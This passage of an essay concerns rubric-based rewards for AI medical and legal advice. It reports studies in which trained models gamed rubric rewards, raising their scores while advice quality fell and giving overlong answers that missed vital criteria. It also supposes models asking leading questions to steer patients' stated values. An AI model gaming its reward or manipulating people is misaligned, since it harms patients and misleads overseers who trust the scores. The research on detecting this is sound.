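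Models sometimes give different advice for the same prompt, so each version needs several runs. A tester should also vary how people express their values. Otherwise a model could learn to recommend surgery whenever the word "spread" appears, even to a man who says spread doesn't worry him much.

### How training could exploit the design

The case for multiplying comes mainly from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). The researchers trained small open models on medical questions with an ordinary rubric reward, then tested them on HealthBench. "Coverage" was the score on the criteria specific to each conversation, the kind that training rewarded. "Appropriateness" was the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were held out of training.

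The smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model gave a 10,900-character answer that failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model can therefore miss the vital criterion and make up the lost points by meeting easy ones.

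Next, they changed how the criteria combined.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each counting only if the answer meets all of it | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
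| One overall rating based on the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

A failure clause is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all the points for its group. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that adding up separate criteria caused part of the loss. But even ProRubric stayed far below the untrained model, probably because a model could still earn points from one group after failing another. A language model judged the answers, so the results don't show how much clinicians would prefer one set over another.

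In a preference-sensitive case, the criteria for asking about values and acknowledging them are the easiest to meet. Under the multiplied score, a model can still learn to ask everyone the same few questions. This is harmless if the questions are good and the model uses the answers, since a careful doctor also asks many patients the same things. A failure clause could cover a system that asks ten questions before giving any information.

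A model could also steer people towards its own recommendation by asking leading questions such as "You'd want the cancer out, wouldn't you?" This could raise concordance by changing what real people say they want, though not with simulated patients, whose profiles are fixed. Researchers should therefore record each real person's values before the conversation starts.

Multiplication can also leave the training algorithm with no better answer to learn from. If a model recommends monitoring to everyone, all 16 sampled answers score zero for a man whose profile favours surgery. ProRubric reports a similar problem when all the criteria were merged into a single group. In about two thirds of the batches of sampled answers, every answer got the same reward.

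A possible remedy is to train the model first on example answers that recommend different options to different people. In the same study, training on example answers without reinforcement learning raised appropriateness to 66.3 but lowered the smaller model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points. Those examples were not about patients' values, so the result supports this remedy only indirectly.

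The grader needs testing as well. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a grader to see when a model began to exploit them. Someone testing this design could plant a bias towards answers that repeat the person's words, then check whether the paired tests reveal it.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses two graders to look for the same kind of problem. Every 20 training steps, the training grader and a stronger one from another model family score the same answers to unfamiliar questions. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training grader rather than to give better answers. The method also leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step. *RubricArmor* explains that this prevents the model from optimising the same rubric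 twice. In the four-part design, only the criteria for questions and explanations should be left out this way. If training left out the gate or the conditional criterion, bad advice would go unpenalised at that step.

### Do fixed criteria have a mathematical limit?

In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues say that any finite, fixed list of criteria is mathematically guaranteed to fail on some tasks. They cite a theorem by Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the scores on $n$ criteria and $R$ the true quality of an answer. The theorem states that for any such list there is some $R$ that differs between answers and yet has no correlation with any weighted sum of the criteria:

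$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_1c_1 + \dots + w_nc_n,\; R) = 0 \quad \text{for all weights } w_1, \dots, w_n$$

The proof treats each criterion as a direction in a space of possible scoring functions. A list of $n$ criteria covers at most $n$ independent directions, so if the space has more than $n$ dimensions, some measure of quality is at right angles to all of them. Even the best choice of weights predicts that measure no better than giving every answer the average score.

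A preference-sensitive decision is a simple example. Let $v$ be $+1$ if a man's values favour surgery and $-1$ if they favour monitoring. Let $a$ be $+1$ if the answer recommends surgery and $-1$ if it recommends monitoring. The advice is good when the two match, so $R = v \times a$. Suppose all four combinations are equally common.

| Man's values ($v$) | Recommendation ($a$) | Quality ($R$) |
|---|---|---|
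| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Answers that recommend surgery have an average quality of zero, and so do answers that recommend monitoring. The criterion "recommends surgery" therefore doesn't correlate with quality, whatever its weight. Adding a criterion for what the man values doesn't help, because no weighted sum of $v$ and $a$ correlates with their product. But the conditional criterion "recommends the option that matches his values" equals $v \times a$, so it predicts quality perfectly.

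Conditional criteria fully avoid the theorem's conclusion only if they cover every combination of values and options. In the table, an average plus three suitable criteria can reproduce any measure of quality, so no direction is left over. Ten yes-or-no priorities would produce 1,024 profiles, and three treatments would bring the total to 3,072 combinations. Most of those priorities would not affect a given decision, so an author needs far fewer criteria in practice, but will still miss some people, such as a man who cares most about dancing at his daughter's wedding in six weeks. When no conditional criterion covers a patient's main priority, a person should judge whether the recommendation fits.

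The theorem is weaker than the survey's account of it. It shows that the list misses some measure of quality, but that measure might be one that nobody cares about. Chen and colleagues also say that a fixed rubric's chance of staying aligned with true quality approaches zero as tasks become more diverse, which the theorem doesn't establish. Gupta and colleagues present their theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of those criteria's performance in complex real settings. The theorem is also about using one list for every question, whereas HealthBench and PRBench use criteria written for individual questions. Those criteria often don't vary between people who ask the same question.

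Chen and colleagues raise a related problem, that a rubric has no fixed standard to grade against when a task has several valid answers. One alternative they describe is to count an answer's errors, since errors may be easier to list than good answers. The gate works this way. The person's own values can then be the standard for choosing among the acceptable options.

### People who want to be told what to do

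Some people don't want to weigh options. Researchers measure this preference with the Control Preferences Scale, which offers five statements ranging from "I prefer to make the final treatment selection" to "I prefer to leave all treatment decisions to my doctor". They usually group the answers into active, collaborative and passive roles.

*Preferred Roles in Treatment Decision Making Among Patients With Cancer* (Singh, 2010) pooled six North American studies. *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded* (Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues, 2020) pooled four German surveys and listed earlier results, including those of a small Canadian study from 1995. *Representativeness of personality and involvement preferences in a web-based survey* covers Danish men, and *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting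 in Jordan* covers patients in Jordan.

| Group | Active | Collaborative | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,169 German men with prostate cancer | 32% | 62% | 5% |
| 6,756 Danish men aged 45 to 70 | 35% | 42% | 24% |
| 3,491 North American cancer patients | 26% | 49% | 25% |
| 200 Jordanian patients with advanced cancer | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 57 Canadian men with prostate cancer (1995) | 19% | 23% | 58% |

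The German figure is probably too low for patients in general, because many of the men were using an online decision aid or belonged to a support group. In the other groups, the share who preferred a passive role ranged from about a quarter to over half, which is too many for a grader to ignore.

Patients who want the doctor to decide may still want to be heard. Of the 391 German men who preferred a passive role, 342 wanted the doctor to seriously consider their opinion first. A system can therefore ask such a man what he fears most and then tell him plainly which treatment to have. His profile would include a conditional criterion such as "gives one recommendation without asking him to choose". If he won't say what he values, any acceptable option should pass, as long as the system gives a reason for it.

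This suggests another paired test, in which two men have the same fears but one wants to decide and the other wants the doctor to decide. Both should get the same recommendation, but only the first should have to choose. Imposing a choice on patients is a real risk. In Singh's data, 39% of patients did not have the role they wanted, and 43% of those had more control than they wanted.

The preferred role can also change. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* combined four trials in which people who used a decision aid were 39% less likely to take a passive role than those who had usual care. The Hospitalist describes a survey of 5,315 cancer patients, who tended to rate their care lower when the doctor had decided alone, even if they had said they preferred that. This justifies checking a patient's preference again once they have heard the options, but it doesn't prove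 that the surveyed patients were wrong about what they wanted, because those who were unhappy for other reasons may have remembered the doctor as more controlling.

### Preferences that the questions help to form

A deeper objection is that people may have no fixed values for a system to discover. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier one had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet when picking between the two but put a higher price on the riskier bet when valuing each separately, and neither answer is obviously their true preference.

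A lawyer could produce the same reversal by accident. If the lawyer asks the client with $50,000 to choose between $80,000 for certain and going to trial, she may choose the $80,000. If the lawyer asks for the lowest settlement she would accept, she may think about the $300,000 and say $150,000. Her first answer means she should take the $120,000 offer, and her second means she should refuse it.

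The rubric can give credit for noticing the conflict. If a profile includes both answers, a conditional criterion could be "points out that she has said she would take $80,000 over a trial but would refuse less than $150,000". The system should then explain again what losing would mean and let her reconsider. If she still can't settle on a view, either recommendation is defensible.

Simulated people hide much of this problem because they answer from a fixed profile, however the system words its questions. Researchers would have to ask some real people for a choice and others for a price, then compare the advice the two groups get. People's standards also shift with experience. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool people use to write rubrics for their own texts, cites research showing that evaluators add, split and revise criteria as they see more examples. The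 tool lets users keep editing their rubrics, and patients should be able to correct their profiles in the same way.

This objection weakens the claim that there is always one right recommendation for a person, but it doesn't justify the fixed rubric, because a man who is unsure how much he minds leakage has no more reason to accept the rubric author's view of it.

### Emergencies, harm to others and expert time

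An emergency such as a suspected heart attack leaves no time to ask about values, so whoever writes such a case should remove the credit for questions and add a failure clause for delay. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes an answer with 2,165 characters before the first instruction to call 911. A paired test works in reverse here, since the advice should stay the same whatever the patient prefers. Legal emergencies often leave more room to discuss goals, because a lawyer can file a claim the day before the deadline and talk with the client afterwards.

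A person's values can't determine whether a risk to someone else is acceptable. A lorry driver with diabetes can't accept the danger of low blood sugar at the wheel on behalf of other drivers. An answer that ignores this should fail outright, as should one that helps a client hide assets from a court. Lawful choices can also hurt people. The son in DLawBench's inheritance case may want the largest share he can get, even if his disabled stepmother loses her home. A good answer would point out that consequence and leave the decision to him. Experts have to decide which choices to leave to the patient or client, and their own values will inevitably affect that judgment.

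Conditional criteria also take longer to write. According to Chen and colleagues, experts spent over 10 hours on each task in one benchmark, and another took more than 2,800 hours for about 2,600 criteria, or roughly 1.1 hours each. At that rate, adding six conditional criteria to each of 500 cases would take about 6.5 hours per case, or more than 3,200 hours in total.

Language models could write the criteria more cheaply, but Chen and colleagues report that replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised the accuracy of AI graders by about 27% on difficult comparisons. The model-written rubrics tended to focus on features such as format and length and to miss unstated requirements.

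Patients and clients could write the profiles instead of doctors and lawyers, probably more accurately, given how badly doctors misjudged what women with breast cancer wanted. Experts would then only have to decide which options are acceptable and which one best fits each profile. Testers could reuse the prostate profiles with many differently worded questions. Cases with one right answer, such as a broken hip or a missed deadline, don't need profiles.
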